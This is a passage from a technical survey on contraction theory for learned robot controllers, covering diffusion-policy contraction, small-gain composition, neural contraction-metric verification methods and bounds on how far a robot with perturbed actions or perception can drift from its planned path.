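da/dt = f(t)·a + h(t)·ε_θ(a, x, t)

from t = 1 (noise) down to t = 0 (the action), where the state x stays fixed, f and h come from the noise schedule, and ε_θ is the trained network. If nearby sampling paths converge, errors made along the way matter less and the final action varies less. Abyaneh and colleagues encourage this with a penalty on the network's Jacobian with respect to the action, so the property isn't guaranteed by design.

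The printed condition for contraction seems to have the direction of time reversed. It requires the Jacobian of the right-hand side to be negative definite, which shrinks gaps as t increases, but sampling runs toward smaller t. Suppose the initial noise has a standard deviation of 1 and sampling is exact under a common noise schedule. If the right actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling shrinks every gap to about a tenth of its size, but the condition fails. If they have a standard deviation of 2, sampling doubles every gap, but the condition holds. The experiments can still show that the trained policies perform better, but they don't confirm the proposed explanation.

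The policies perform somewhat better. On the D4RL benchmark, where agents learn from recorded data with rewards, they scored 65.7 on average, compared with 61.2 for EDP, the method they build on. On robomimic, their average success rate with a transformer network was 78%, compared with 64% for the method they extend. With a U-Net network, it was 90%, compared with 88% for the standard diffusion policy, a difference well within the reported spread. The advantage was clearer when Abyaneh and colleagues trained on only 10% of the data. On a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task, the policy solved three of four tasks and had a higher success rate than its baseline.

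None of this ensures that the loop between the policy and the environment contracts. A sampler that always converges to u = 0.2x still gives the policy from the earlier example, which raised a stable loop's factor from 0.9 to 1.1. In the bound C·ε/(1 − ρ), a contracting sampler can reduce ε, but ρ depends on how the chosen action changes with the state. Abyaneh and colleagues leave the network's sensitivity to the state for future work.

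### Rules for combining parts

When do contracting parts make a contracting whole? Let e₁ and e₂ be the gaps between two runs in each of two blocks. If the blocks contract at rates c₁ and c₂ on their own, and k₁₂ and k₂₁ limit how strongly each gap drives the other, then

de₁/dt ≤ −c₁e₁ + k₁₂e₂,
de₂/dt ≤ −c₂e₂ + k₂₁e₁.

In a cascade, block 2 has no effect on block 1, so k₁₂ = 0. The first gap fades, and the second block then has a fading input, so both gaps vanish as long as k₂₁ is bounded. In a feedback connection, a gap in block 2 can cause a gap of up to k₁₂/c₁ times its size in block 1, which comes back multiplied by up to k₂₁/c₂. The gaps die out if the product of these two factors is below 1:

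k₁₂·k₂₁ < c₁·c₂.

This is a small-gain condition. For a numerical example, take a planned position p and an arm position x:

dp/dt = −p + k·x, dx/dt = 4(p − x).

The plan contracts at rate 1 and the arm at rate 4. When k = 0, the plan does not depend on the arm, so the system is a cascade. If two plans start 1 apart and the arms start together, the arms separate by up to 0.63 before they converge. When k is above zero, the plan also depends on the arm, and the small-gain condition is 4k < 4, or k < 1. If that condition holds, errors of up to 0.01 in both equations move the arm by at most 0.0125/(1 − k).

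| Feedback k | Largest arm deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | no limit |

The condition ignores the sign of the coupling, so it can reject a good design. With k = −1.5, the condition is not met, but the arm's position now pushes the plan back toward zero and the loop is stable.

### A cascade for reinforcement learning

*Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2024) uses the cascade rule to design a controller. The method changes the coordinates of the state and the action at every time step so that the system splits into a chain of blocks, each affecting only the later ones. A separate network controls each block. Ensuring contraction then requires only linear limits on how each network's output changes with its inputs, and the learning algorithm doesn't have to change.

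Song and colleagues tested it on a simulated peg that has to touch an elastic surface with a given force. Ordinary PPO learned the task well, and only 8 of 8,000 runs oscillated with large errors. After they changed the physical parameters, 163 did. The constrained version stayed accurate, with errors about a hundred times smaller. I find this the most useful result in the paper, because an instability in 0.1% of runs is easy to dismiss as noise.

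In a simulated maze with a robot arm, the new method kept contact forces below 1 newton in 99.93% of steps, compared with 65.88% for HIRO, an existing hierarchical learning method. This comparison is less controlled because HIRO planned joint positions, while the new method planned the position of the peg, which is easier.

The guarantee requires a known linear approximation of the dynamics at each state and as many actions as state variables. It also assumes that the coordinate change eventually stops varying. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting limits are conservative, partly because they chose the metric to separate the blocks rather than to allow the widest range of policies.

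### When the policy has to estimate the state

Most robots can't measure their full state, so an observer estimates it from sensor readings and the controller acts on the estimate. For linear systems, the classical separation principle allows engineers to design the two parts independently. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, prove a nonlinear version under four conditions:

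- With the true state available, the controller makes the system contract at rate c_K toward an equilibrium.
- The controller has Lipschitz constant ℓ_K, and the system's rate of change has Lipschitz constant ℓ_u in the action.
- When the estimate is exactly right, the observer predicts the same motion as the real system.
- For any given actions and readings, the observer contracts at rate c_O.

Under the third condition, the true state follows a possible trajectory of the observer, given the same actions and readings. Because the observer contracts, its estimate converges to the true state, and the estimation error acts as a fading disturbance on the controlled system. With c_K = 1, c_O = 4, ℓ_u = 1 and ℓ_K = 3, an initial estimation error of 0.1 can push a system that starts at equilibrium at most about 0.047 away from it before the system returns.

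The complete loop is globally exponentially stable but need not be contracting. The theorem also covers systems that are unstable without control, which the usual combination rules exclude because they require each block to contract on its own.

The same argument applies to lasting action errors. Suppose the executed action differs from the commanded one by up to 0.01 and the observer receives only the command. If all errors are measured in the same norm, the error in the state estimate is eventually at most 0.01/4 = 0.0025. The controller turns this into a further action error of at most 0.0075, so the state ends up within 0.0175 of the equilibrium. With perfect knowledge of the state, the bound would be 0.01.

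### What the guarantee costs in expressiveness

A network that must contract can't represent every motion, and some designs exclude more than they need to. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues intend their Jacobian to be symmetric, which makes its eigenvalues real and prevents motions from spiraling into the target. Jaffe and colleagues allow asymmetry through the S − Sᵀ term. On a simulated two-link pendulum, which oscillates, their average path error was 0.03, compared with 1.35 for their own implementation of the symmetric design. *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) later added an asymmetric part to lift the symmetry restriction.

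The weights a certificate permits also depend on what it assumes about the activation function. For the one-neuron network dx/dt = −x + σ(wx), assuming only that the slope of σ lies between −1 and 1 guarantees contraction only for weights w between −1 and 1. Common activations never decrease, so we can narrow the slope's range to between 0 and 1, which guarantees contraction for any w below 1, including −10. Gokhale and colleagues prove that this narrower range also enlarges the set of permitted weights for whole networks.

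A policy built to contract can lose little accuracy if its other parts are flexible enough. From the demonstrated starting states, the REN planner matched the two-dimensional handwriting with an error of 0.65, slightly better than the best stable planner at 0.72. Without coupling layers the error rose to 2.41, although a larger REN without them reached 0.50 and took much longer to train. A faster contraction rate does reduce accuracy somewhat. On a long, winding motion, the error was 0.074 with a low rate and 0.097 with a high one. Training on the two-dimensional handwriting took about 30 minutes, compared with one minute for behaviour cloning.

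A flexible network may also contract too slowly to be useful. In the extended version of their method, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues compared four ways of setting the constant η on a grid around the demonstrations. The slowest contraction rates were about 0.01 for two of them and 0.0001 for the other two. A velocity error of 0.01 could therefore cause a lasting deviation of up to 1 or 100, according to the bound ε/λ. A REN lets the designer set a minimum rate in advance.

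Global contraction restricts a rule that doesn't change with time to a single goal, and more flexible layers can't remove that restriction. The robomimic demonstrations end in different places, and Abyaneh and colleagues report that their planner learned to contract toward an average of those endpoints. That was good enough for tasks with similar endings, but for a robot choosing between two trays, the average could fall in the gap between them.

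## How is contraction proved for a neural network controller?

To prove that a loop contracts in a region, we have to show that the metric inequality holds at every state in the region, and there are infinitely many of them. Write the left side of the inequality as

S(x) = Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ + 2λM,

where J is the Jacobian of the loop with the policy inside it, and let g(x) be the largest eigenvalue of S(x). Training can push g below zero at sampled states, but a proof needs an upper limit on g that also holds between the samples. (To bound the distance between two runs, we also have to keep the curve connecting them inside the region.)

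### Checking a grid with a margin

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, and every state in the region is within τ of a grid point. Then g can rise by at most L·τ between any state's nearest grid point and the state itself. So if g is at most −L·τ at every grid point, it is at most zero throughout the region.

The number of points depends on the slack s, the amount by which g stays below zero over the whole region. Take a box that runs from −B to B along each of n axes, with N evenly spaced points per axis. The centre of each cell is B√n/(N − 1) from its corners. The check is certain to succeed once L times this distance is no more than s, which Preciado rearranges as

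N ≥ 1 + B√n·L/s.

With B = 1, L = 50 and s = 0.5, a two-dimensional region needs 143 points per axis, or about 20,000 in all. A ten-dimensional region needs 318 per axis, or about 10²⁵ in all. At a billion points per second, the check would take more than 300 million years.

The value of L also needs a proof. Sun and colleagues based part of theirs on sampled gradients, so it was not fully proved. Preciado proves a value for polynomial systems and metrics, where the entries of S and their derivatives are polynomials with known coefficients. If every variable lies between −r and r, a polynomial can't exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values when every variable equals r. Cutting the region into small boxes and rewriting the polynomial around the centre of each one tightens this limit. The program also rounds upper limits up and lower limits down, so rounding errors can't make a violation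 pass the check.

These proved constants tend to be large compared with the slack. Among the metrics that Preciado certified on a two-dimensional polynomial system, the median ratio of estimated slack to L was 0.0057. If the same ratio held in higher dimensions, a billion points would be enough for three dimensions but not for four.

### Bounding a whole box at once

Bound propagation uses boxes instead of points. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, we start with an interval for each state variable and work out an interval for every later quantity. If p lies between 1 and 2 and q between −1 and 3, then p + q lies between 0 and 5 and p·q between −2 and 6. For the lower limit of a neural network unit's weighted sum, we use the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. If the activation function is increasing, applying it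 to the sum's limits gives the limits of the unit's output.

The resulting interval always contains the true values, but it can be far too wide because the method treats quantities that depend on the same state as if they varied independently. For example, when x lies between −1 and 1, x − ReLU(x) lies between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range of ReLU(x), 0 to 1, from the range of x, −1 to 1, and gives −2 to 1.

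Linear bound propagation tracks the shared state by enclosing each nonlinear step between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below (x + 1)/2 and above αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line gives x − ReLU(x) ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The lower line with α = 1 gives x − ReLU(x) ≤ 0, so the bounds are −1 and 0, which is the exact range in this case.

In a deep network, the method works backward from the output, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds until only the state variables remain. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this takes about as long as computing a gradient. α,β-CROWN also handles Jacobians by adding the steps of the chain rule to the calculation and bounding them in the same way.

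When the limit is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the verifier cuts the box in two and computes new limits for each half. These limits are tighter because straight lines fit a curved function better on a smaller box. α,β-CROWN cuts either the longest side or the side along which its linear bound changes most, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It also follows gradients to search for points that violate the condition. A run therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or a time-out.

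Splitting boxes only where necessary can greatly reduce computation. Preciado used adaptive boxes to recheck three metrics that had passed on a grid of about four million points. The new checks needed 121, 47 and 83 boxes, and each took about a tenth of a second or less instead of about three seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods prove slightly different margins. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

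### From uncertain entries to an eigenvalue

Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of S, but we need a limit on the largest eigenvalue of S. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, builds a new matrix from the intervals. Each diagonal entry is the upper limit of the corresponding entry of S, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value the corresponding entry could have. For any vector v, vᵀSv cannot decrease if we replace S with the new matrix and each component of v with its absolute value. So if the new matrix has no positive eigenvalue, neither does S anywhere in the box.

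Davydov used this test to train a controller and a metric for an inverted pendulum. Training started with a tiny region divided into 256 boxes and enlarged the region whenever all the boxes passed the test. The final region covers angles up to about 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities up to 5.33. The controller limits its torque to four times the maximum torque from gravity. However, the derivation sets the required rate λ to zero for simplicity, so passing the test shows only that displacements don't grow in the metric. Action errors could still accumulate.

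The test can also reject an acceptable matrix. For example, a three-by-three matrix with −1 in every position has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0. Replacing the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values raises the largest eigenvalue to 1, so the matrix fails the test even though every entry is known exactly.

Harapanahalli and colleagues use an exact test instead. The largest eigenvalue reaches its maximum when every entry is at one end of its interval, so checking these corner matrices is enough. But an n-by-n matrix has n² entries and thus 2^(n²) corners. For n = 10 that is 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰.

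Most of these corners don't need checking. Each entry of a corner matrix is the centre of its interval plus or minus the radius. For a given vector v, the worst matrix adds the radius where the two matching components of v have the same sign and subtracts it where they have opposite signs. It depends only on the signs of v's components, and ten components have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. Flipping all the signs gives the same matrix, so 512 checks would be enough. This reduction comes from a 1994 result by Rohn and is exact for a given set of intervals.

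### Why the order of multiplication matters

The intervals can still be wider than necessary. Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this problem by rearranging the inequality before bounding it. Their network outputs a matrix Θ, and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ + aI. In place of S, they bound the asymmetric matrix

G = a(J + λI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + λI)),

where Θ̇ is the rate at which Θ changes along the trajectory. Since S = G + Gᵀ, a test on G is equivalent to the usual test at any single state. The two can give different results over a box.

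Their scalar example has a = 0 and λ = 0.5, with Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. The usual form is

S = 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2λΘ².

Interval arithmetic limits the three terms to 2, −1.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5, so the test fails. But the first and third terms reach their limits only at Θ = 1, and the second only at Θ = 0.5. The rearranged form is

2G = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + λ)).

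Here Θ(J + λ) is at most 1.5 and Θ̇ is at most −1.5, so the bracket and 2G both have an upper limit of 0. The test now passes, although the system and the metric are the same as before.

### A certified controller for a quadrotor

The corner test also provides a training loss. For each box, Harapanahalli and colleagues add a penalty if the worst corner is positive and another if the metric might exceed its upper limit b. Once the loss is zero on every box, the policy and the metric are certified without a separate proof.

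They applied this to a quadrotor model with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity, one for thrust and three for orientation. The action sets how fast the thrust and the three orientation angles change. The policy and the metric each had two hidden layers of 32 units. The region extends 10 units from the centre in each position coordinate and 5 in each velocity coordinate, with roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. They enlarged the region in steps during training and divided it into only 100 boxes by cutting along roll and pitch. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program. Each pass over the region requires about 100,000 corner checks, far fewer than the 10²⁵ grid points in the earlier example.

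The trained policy can also follow any feasible target trajectory x′ with actions u′. The controller applies

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′,

which requires only two evaluations of the network and no search for a shortest curve. For this to work, changing the action by a fixed amount must not affect the contraction inequality. In the quadrotor, it is enough for the metric to depend only on position and velocity, which the action doesn't change directly. An action error is also just a change in the action, so the same condition covers bounded action errors.

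The certificate has a = 1, b = 50 and λ = 0.1, which give an overshoot constant of √50, or about 7.1, and a gain of about 71. An action error of size 0.01 could therefore cause a lasting deviation of up to 0.71. A quadrotor flying level is only 0.39 radians of roll from the edge of the certified region, so a deviation that large could take it outside. For the bound to guarantee that it stays inside, errors must be below about 0.0056.

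The same calculation limits the starting states we can certify. Suppose the target is level flight and the distance to the nearest edge of the region is 0.39. Using only the limits a and b, we can guarantee convergence from starts within 0.39/7.1, or about 0.056, of the target. If positions are in metres and the start differs from the target only in position, that is less than six centimetres in a region 20 metres wide. We could certify more starts by using the metric itself, but its exact distances are difficult to find.

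The controller did much better than this in simulation. Harapanahalli and colleagues started 100 runs at random states throughout the region, and the controller brought them to the target trajectory. Some runs left the certified region and came back. The authors suggest that the loose bounds may have made the loop more robust than the proof can show.

The main limitation they name is that they don't prove forward invariance, so runs can leave the region, as some did. The training also doesn't limit the actions, so when a real motor reaches its maximum thrust, the loop is no longer the one in the proof. Davydov's pendulum controller avoids this by including the torque limit in the network. The number of corner checks per box doubles with each added state variable, so 30 variables would require about a billion.

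### When a valid metric fails the check

We can also keep training and proof separate and alternate between them. This is counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. A learner proposes a metric that satisfies the inequality at a set of sampled states.
2. A verifier tries to prove the inequality over the whole region.
3. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and the learner adds them to its samples and trains again.

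The states it returns need not be true violations. A grid check requires g ≤ −L·τ, so a metric with g slightly below zero everywhere is valid but still fails. Preciado studied how this can trap the learner, using the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²

on the square from −2 to 2. Training stopped penalizing a sample once g, divided by the trace of M, was at most −0.05. On a grid with 121 points per axis, τ is about 0.024. The median L among metrics that Preciado later certified was 8.6, and with that value the verifier would require a margin of 0.2. A metric can thus satisfy every training sample, with no penalty left to change it, while the verifier keeps rejecting it. The loop got stuck in this way in 19 of 20 runs.

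Requiring a margin of 1.3·L·τ in training removes the mismatch, but all 20 runs failed on the coarse grid. The learner reached larger margins by making the metric vary more sharply, which raised L, by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and therefore the required margin. On a finer grid with 2,001 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. All 20 succeeded on that grid with a fixed training margin, so the improvement came from the finer grid.

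Preciado tested a model of two connected power generators. On a medium-sized region, none of the 20 metrics from the counterexample-guided loop passed with a limit of 8,191 boxes, but two passed when the limit rose to 65,535. A rejected metric may therefore need a better proof instead of more training. On the smallest region, all 20 passed, but so did all 20 metrics from a learner that never received counterexamples. The experiment thus gives little evidence that the counterexamples helped.

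### Proofs without derivatives, and proofs by logic

The methods so far need the Jacobian of the loop, which rules out networks with ReLU kinks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, developed the test mentioned earlier, which compares nearby states instead. If F(x) is the next state of the closed loop, they require

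‖F(x) − F(x + δ)‖ ≤ ρ·‖δ‖

for every small offset δ, measuring the left side with the metric at F(x) and the right side with the metric at x. As with infinitesimal displacements, a curve between two distant states then shrinks piece by piece.

They verify this with α,β-CROWN, which works only on boxes, whereas the region of interest is usually curved. They first find a Lyapunov function V and prove that no run leaves the region where V is below some level. The verifier then shows that, for every state x and offset δ in a surrounding box, either the distance between x and x + δ shrinks or one of the two states lies outside the region. This proof includes forward invariance, which the quadrotor proof lacks. However, the offset doubles the number of variables, so a two-dimensional system requires a proof in four dimensions.

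The table gives the share of each forward-invariant region that they certified, the share certified with a constant metric, and the time the verifier took with the neural metric.

| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two power generators | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
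| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

All four systems have two state variables, and only the pendulum has a neural controller, which other researchers had already trained. The proofs apply to simulations with time steps of 0.05, so their difference from the continuous systems is a further source of error. Li and colleagues report no decay factors or bounds on the metrics, so we can't compute a gain from their results.

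A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver offers a more general kind of proof. It analyzes the formula for the condition until it finds a state in the region that violates it or proves that none exists. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) verify neural Lyapunov functions this way in *LyZNet*, and Fitzsimmons and Liu (2024) did the same for neural contraction metrics. According to Preciado, Fitzsimmons and Liu computed metrics for systems with no controller to design and verified the metrics after training.

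SMT proofs of matrix inequalities become expensive as the dimension grows. The usual method turns the inequality into conditions on determinants, and Li and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 1 of them for n state variables. For n = 10 that is 1,023, nearly the same as the number of corner checks for the quadrotor. But a corner check finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of fixed numbers, whereas the SMT solver has to prove that a complicated function keeps its sign over a whole region. (A strict inequality needs only n determinants, though the largest of them is just as complicated.)

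### When a constant metric is enough

Li and colleagues took their constant metric from a quadratic Lyapunov function, which proves convergence to an equilibrium but may be a poor choice for comparing trajectories. The table above may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that metrics need to vary with the state.

Preciado found a constant metric for the system that required millions of grid points, and we can check it by hand. Let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1, and require a rate of λ = 0.4. Then S has rows (−14.4, 2x₁) and (2x₁, −1.2). Its diagonal entries are negative, and its determinant is 17.28 − 4x₁², which is at least 1.28 when x₁ lies between −2 and 2. So S is negative definite on the whole square. The choice M = I fails wherever |x₁| is above 0.6.

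The hand-made metric also gives a better bound. Its overshoot constant is √12, or about 3.5, so its gain for errors in dx/dt is about 8.7. One of the learned metrics has an overshoot constant of 7.7 and a gain of about 19. (A run that starts at (2, 2) leaves the square, so these bounds don't cover every run.)

The constant metric that passed on the smallest region of the power model failed on the two larger ones, though another constant metric might have worked there. It makes sense to try a good constant metric before training a neural network metric, since a constant one is easier to verify and simplifies the condition on connecting curves.

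### What each method has proved

| Method | Type of system | Most state variables | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver (Fitzsimmons and Liu) | Continuous time, no controller to design | 2 in the examples that later papers reuse | The metric inequality, checked after training |
| Local comparison (Li and colleagues) | Discrete time, existing controller, kinks permitted | 2 | Contraction on a region that no run leaves |
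| Single bounding matrix (Davydov) | Continuous time, controller trained with the metric | 2 | The metric inequality on a box, with limited torque |
| Corner checks (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Continuous time, controller trained with the metric | 10 | The metric inequality on a box, at a rate of 0.1 |
| Counterexample-guided loop (Preciado) | Continuous time, no controller to design | 3 | The metric inequality with a margin, plus tolerance to model error |

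The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in difficulty. The quadrotor's equations are simple in six of their ten variables, so cutting the region along two angles was enough. In Preciado's three-dimensional example, 11 of 20 runs produced a certificate, and those needed a median of about 10,000 boxes.

### Spare margin as tolerance for model error

All of these proofs concern a set of equations that will differ from the real system, but a margin in the proof can cover some of the difference. Suppose g is at most −η throughout the region, for some η > 0. Since M never exceeds b, η is at least (η/b)·M, so the loop contracts at a rate of λ + η/(2b) instead of λ.

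As in the earlier comparison of a simulator with a real robot, a residual (the real dynamics minus the model) of size at most δ₀, with a Jacobian of norm at most δ₁, can use up μ·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁ of the margin, where μ limits how quickly the metric varies. If η is larger than this, Preciado proves that the real system contracts at a rate of at least

λ + (η − μ·δ₀ − 2b·δ₁)/(2b).

For one certified metric on the polynomial system, η was 0.0386, b was 5.94 and μ was 1.87. Preciado added a quadratic error to the dynamics and increased it until it used up the proved margin. At that point the size of the error was at most about 0.0032 and its Jacobian was at most about 0.0028. The Jacobian term accounted for about 85% of the margin used. The limit is conservative, because g was still negative at every grid point when the error was four times as large.

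In another test, Preciado fitted a model to 12 noiseless trajectories of the polynomial system and certified a metric for the model. The regression matched its training targets to within about 10⁻¹⁵, but the model still differed slightly from the true system because those targets were velocities estimated from positions 0.01 time units before and after each moment. Preciado proved limits of about 0.0005 on both the residual and its Jacobian. Together these used about 95% of a margin of 0.005, so the certificate carried over to the true system. Preciado could prove these limits only because the true equations were available for comparison.

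## How far can an agent with perturbed actions drift, and when is that safe?

A certificate for a closed loop gives a bound on how far the state can move for a given size of action error. To tell whether a robot can hit something, we also need to know how large the errors can be and how much room the robot has.

### From the observation to the obstacle

Suppose a robot's observation of its state is off by at most 0.004. Its policy has Lipschitz constant L = 5, and its closed loop satisfies the exponential incremental bound with C = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Every state on the intended trajectory is at least 0.5 away from the nearest unsafe state.

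1. The observation error changes the action by at most 5 × 0.004, so ε = 0.02.
2. The gain C/(1 − ρ) is 20, so the deviation never exceeds 0.4.
3. The clearance is 0.5, so the robot can't reach an unsafe state.

With ρ = 0.95, the gain is 40 and the deviation can be as large as 0.8. The loop is still stable and may never cause a collision, but the bound no longer rules one out. After t steps the bound is 0.8·(1 − 0.95^t), which stays below 0.5 for the first 19 steps, so a task of 19 steps or fewer is still safe.

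We can also calculate the allowed errors from the clearance. At ρ = 0.9, a clearance of 0.5 allows action errors of up to 0.025 and observation errors of up to 0.005. At ρ = 0.95, both limits are half as large. The constants must describe the loop with the deployed policy, since Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a stable expert doesn't guarantee a stable learner.

For the second link, the tutorial by Tsukamoto and colleagues describes how to limit a network's L by rescaling every weight matrix to a chosen norm during training. With ReLU units and four weight matrices of norm 1.49, L is at most 1.49⁴, or about 4.93.

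But a smaller L isn't always safer. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −K·x, and suppose the observation is off by at most v. For K between 0.1 and 1.1, the action error is at most K·v, the loop's factor is 1.1 − K, and the deviation is at most K·v/(K − 0.1). Lowering K from 1.1 to 0.11 makes the action error ten times smaller but raises the limit on the deviation from 1.1v to 11v, because the weaker policy barely stabilizes the system.

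The certificate also has to cover the policy the robot runs. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the observation many times and takes the most common action. This gives a radius within which changes to the observation can't change the smoothed policy's action. But smoothing lowers the success rate without attacks to about 65%, so the researchers deploy the unsmoothed policy. They state that the certificate doesn't cover this policy, and they use the radius only to check how smooth the trained policy is.

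Even a valid certificate for each action wouldn't limit how far the path can drift. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that sequential decisions are substantially harder to certify than single predictions.

Without a stable loop, the only bound we have on the deviation grows exponentially with time. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) derives such a bound for a learned controller, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) derives one for discrete time. If the Lipschitz constant is 1.1, action errors are at most 0.02, and each error shifts the next state by at most its own size, the bound guarantees a deviation below 0.5 for only the first 13 steps.

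### Obstacles that move

People and vehicles may react to the robot, so its deviation can also change where they go. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* bounds this effect. For example, if a pedestrian's path can shift by up to a quarter as much as the robot's, a robot deviation of 0.4 can shift the pedestrian by 0.1. The gap between them can then shrink by 0.5, which is the whole clearance.

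Predictions of an obstacle's future position are also uncertain. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) proposes a safety check for robots that choose among action chunks sampled from a trained diffusion policy. The check subtracts a margin for errors in the obstacle forecast from the predicted clearance, and requires the remainder to be at least δ, the largest error in the robot's own predicted position. If the predicted clearance is 0.5 and the forecast margin is 0.15, the remainder is 0.35, so the check fails when δ is 0.4.

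A separate network, the critic, ranks the chunks that pass. Even a completely wrong ranking cannot make a certified chunk unsafe, because the critic does not affect which chunks pass. The forecast margins come from past episodes, though, so they hold for a new episode only with a chosen probability.

A planner can use the same calculation to choose a path. The states within the deviation limit form a tube around the planned path, and the planner searches for a path whose whole tube avoids the obstacles. In a simulation by Tsukamoto and colleagues, spacecraft stayed inside such a tube and avoided circular obstacles despite disturbances. The tube's width can vary. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the limit on model error vary with the state, which steers the planner toward regions where the robot can follow its path more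 accurately. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) adds the errors of a learned vision system and uses the controller's Lipschitz constant to bound their effect on the actions.

### The limit has to hold wherever the robot can go

In the opening example, the error limit ε = 0.02 held at every state because the Lipschitz constant applied everywhere. If we have checked that limit only within 0.3 of the intended trajectory, we can't rely on the calculated deviation of 0.4, even though it is less than the clearance. As with the tube around an expert's run, the errors would have to be at most 0.015 to keep the deviation within 0.3.

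The deviation must therefore stay within the smallest of three distances: how far the action limit holds, how far the stability certificate holds, and how far the nearest unsafe state is. Deng and Wang's regional ISS can combine the last two if the permitted set of states excludes the unsafe ones.

A small average error isn't enough to guarantee safety. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) describes an unstable one-dimensional system whose perception is accurate on an interval except near one point. A reference trajectory within the interval can lead the system to that point, where the perception error sends it out of the interval. If test states rarely fall near that point, the average error will still be small.

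### Errors that grow with the deviation

A vision system usually gets worse as the robot moves away from the states in its training data. We can model this by bounding the action error by ε + κ·‖e‖, where ‖e‖ is the size of the current deviation and κ is how fast the error bound grows with it.

Let E be the largest deviation over some number of steps. No action error in that time exceeds ε + κ·E, so the exponential bound gives

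E ≤ C·(ε + κ·E)/(1 − ρ).

Moving the terms with E to one side gives

E ≤ C·ε/(1 − ρ − C·κ), provided that C·κ < 1 − ρ.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it holds for all time. The table uses C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02.

| Growth of the error, κ | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | none |

At κ = 0.02 the deviation is still bounded, but the bound exceeds the clearance of 0.5. At κ = 0.05 there is no bound.

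A simple loop reaches these limits, so they aren't just cautious. Suppose the deviation e follows e(t+1) = 0.9·e(t) + 2·d(t), where the action error d(t) is 0.02 + κ·e(t). Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 + 2κ and adds 0.04. At κ = 0.05 the multiplier is 1, so old deviations never fade, and the total passes the clearance of 0.5 at step 13.

For imitation, κ measures how much the learner's reaction to a deviation differs from the expert's, and C and ρ describe the expert's closed loop. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) uses a bound on the Jacobian of the difference between the two policies to limit κ.

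The continuous-time result has the same form. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, start from a contracting controller and replace it with a learned approximation whose error is at most ε + κ times the distance from the target. With overshoot constant R = √(b/a), contraction rate λ and actuator strength L_u, the lasting deviation is at most

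R·L_u·ε/(λ − R·L_u·κ),

as long as the denominator is positive.

This condition can be very strict. The quadrotor certificate by Harapanahalli and colleagues has R ≈ 7.1 and λ = 0.1. With L_u = 1, κ must stay below about 0.014, and a κ half that large doubles the gain from 71 to about 141. Tsukamoto and colleagues assume the error limit only on a bounded set, and they argue empirically that a well-trained network will meet it. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the robot leaves that set.

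### Staying close to the training data

Vision makes the problem circular. Perception is accurate only near the training data, and the robot stays near the training data only if perception is accurate. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, resolve this for linear systems with known dynamics. They assume that the perception error is at most R₀ at the training states and grows by at most S per unit of distance from them, up to a radius r. Let g be the gain from perception error to state, and let D be how far the robot would be from its training data if perception were perfect. If g·S is below 1, the distance from the training data is at most

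(D + g·R₀)/(1 − g·S),

and this must be no larger than r.

In the running example, a perception error first passes through the policy, so g is 5 × 20 = 100. With R₀ = 0.004, S = 0.004 and D = 0, the limit is 0.67, the same as for κ = 0.02. If the planned path is 0.1 from the training data, the limit rises to 0.83. Both limits exceed 0.5, so a robot whose perception we have checked only within 0.5 has no guarantee in either case.

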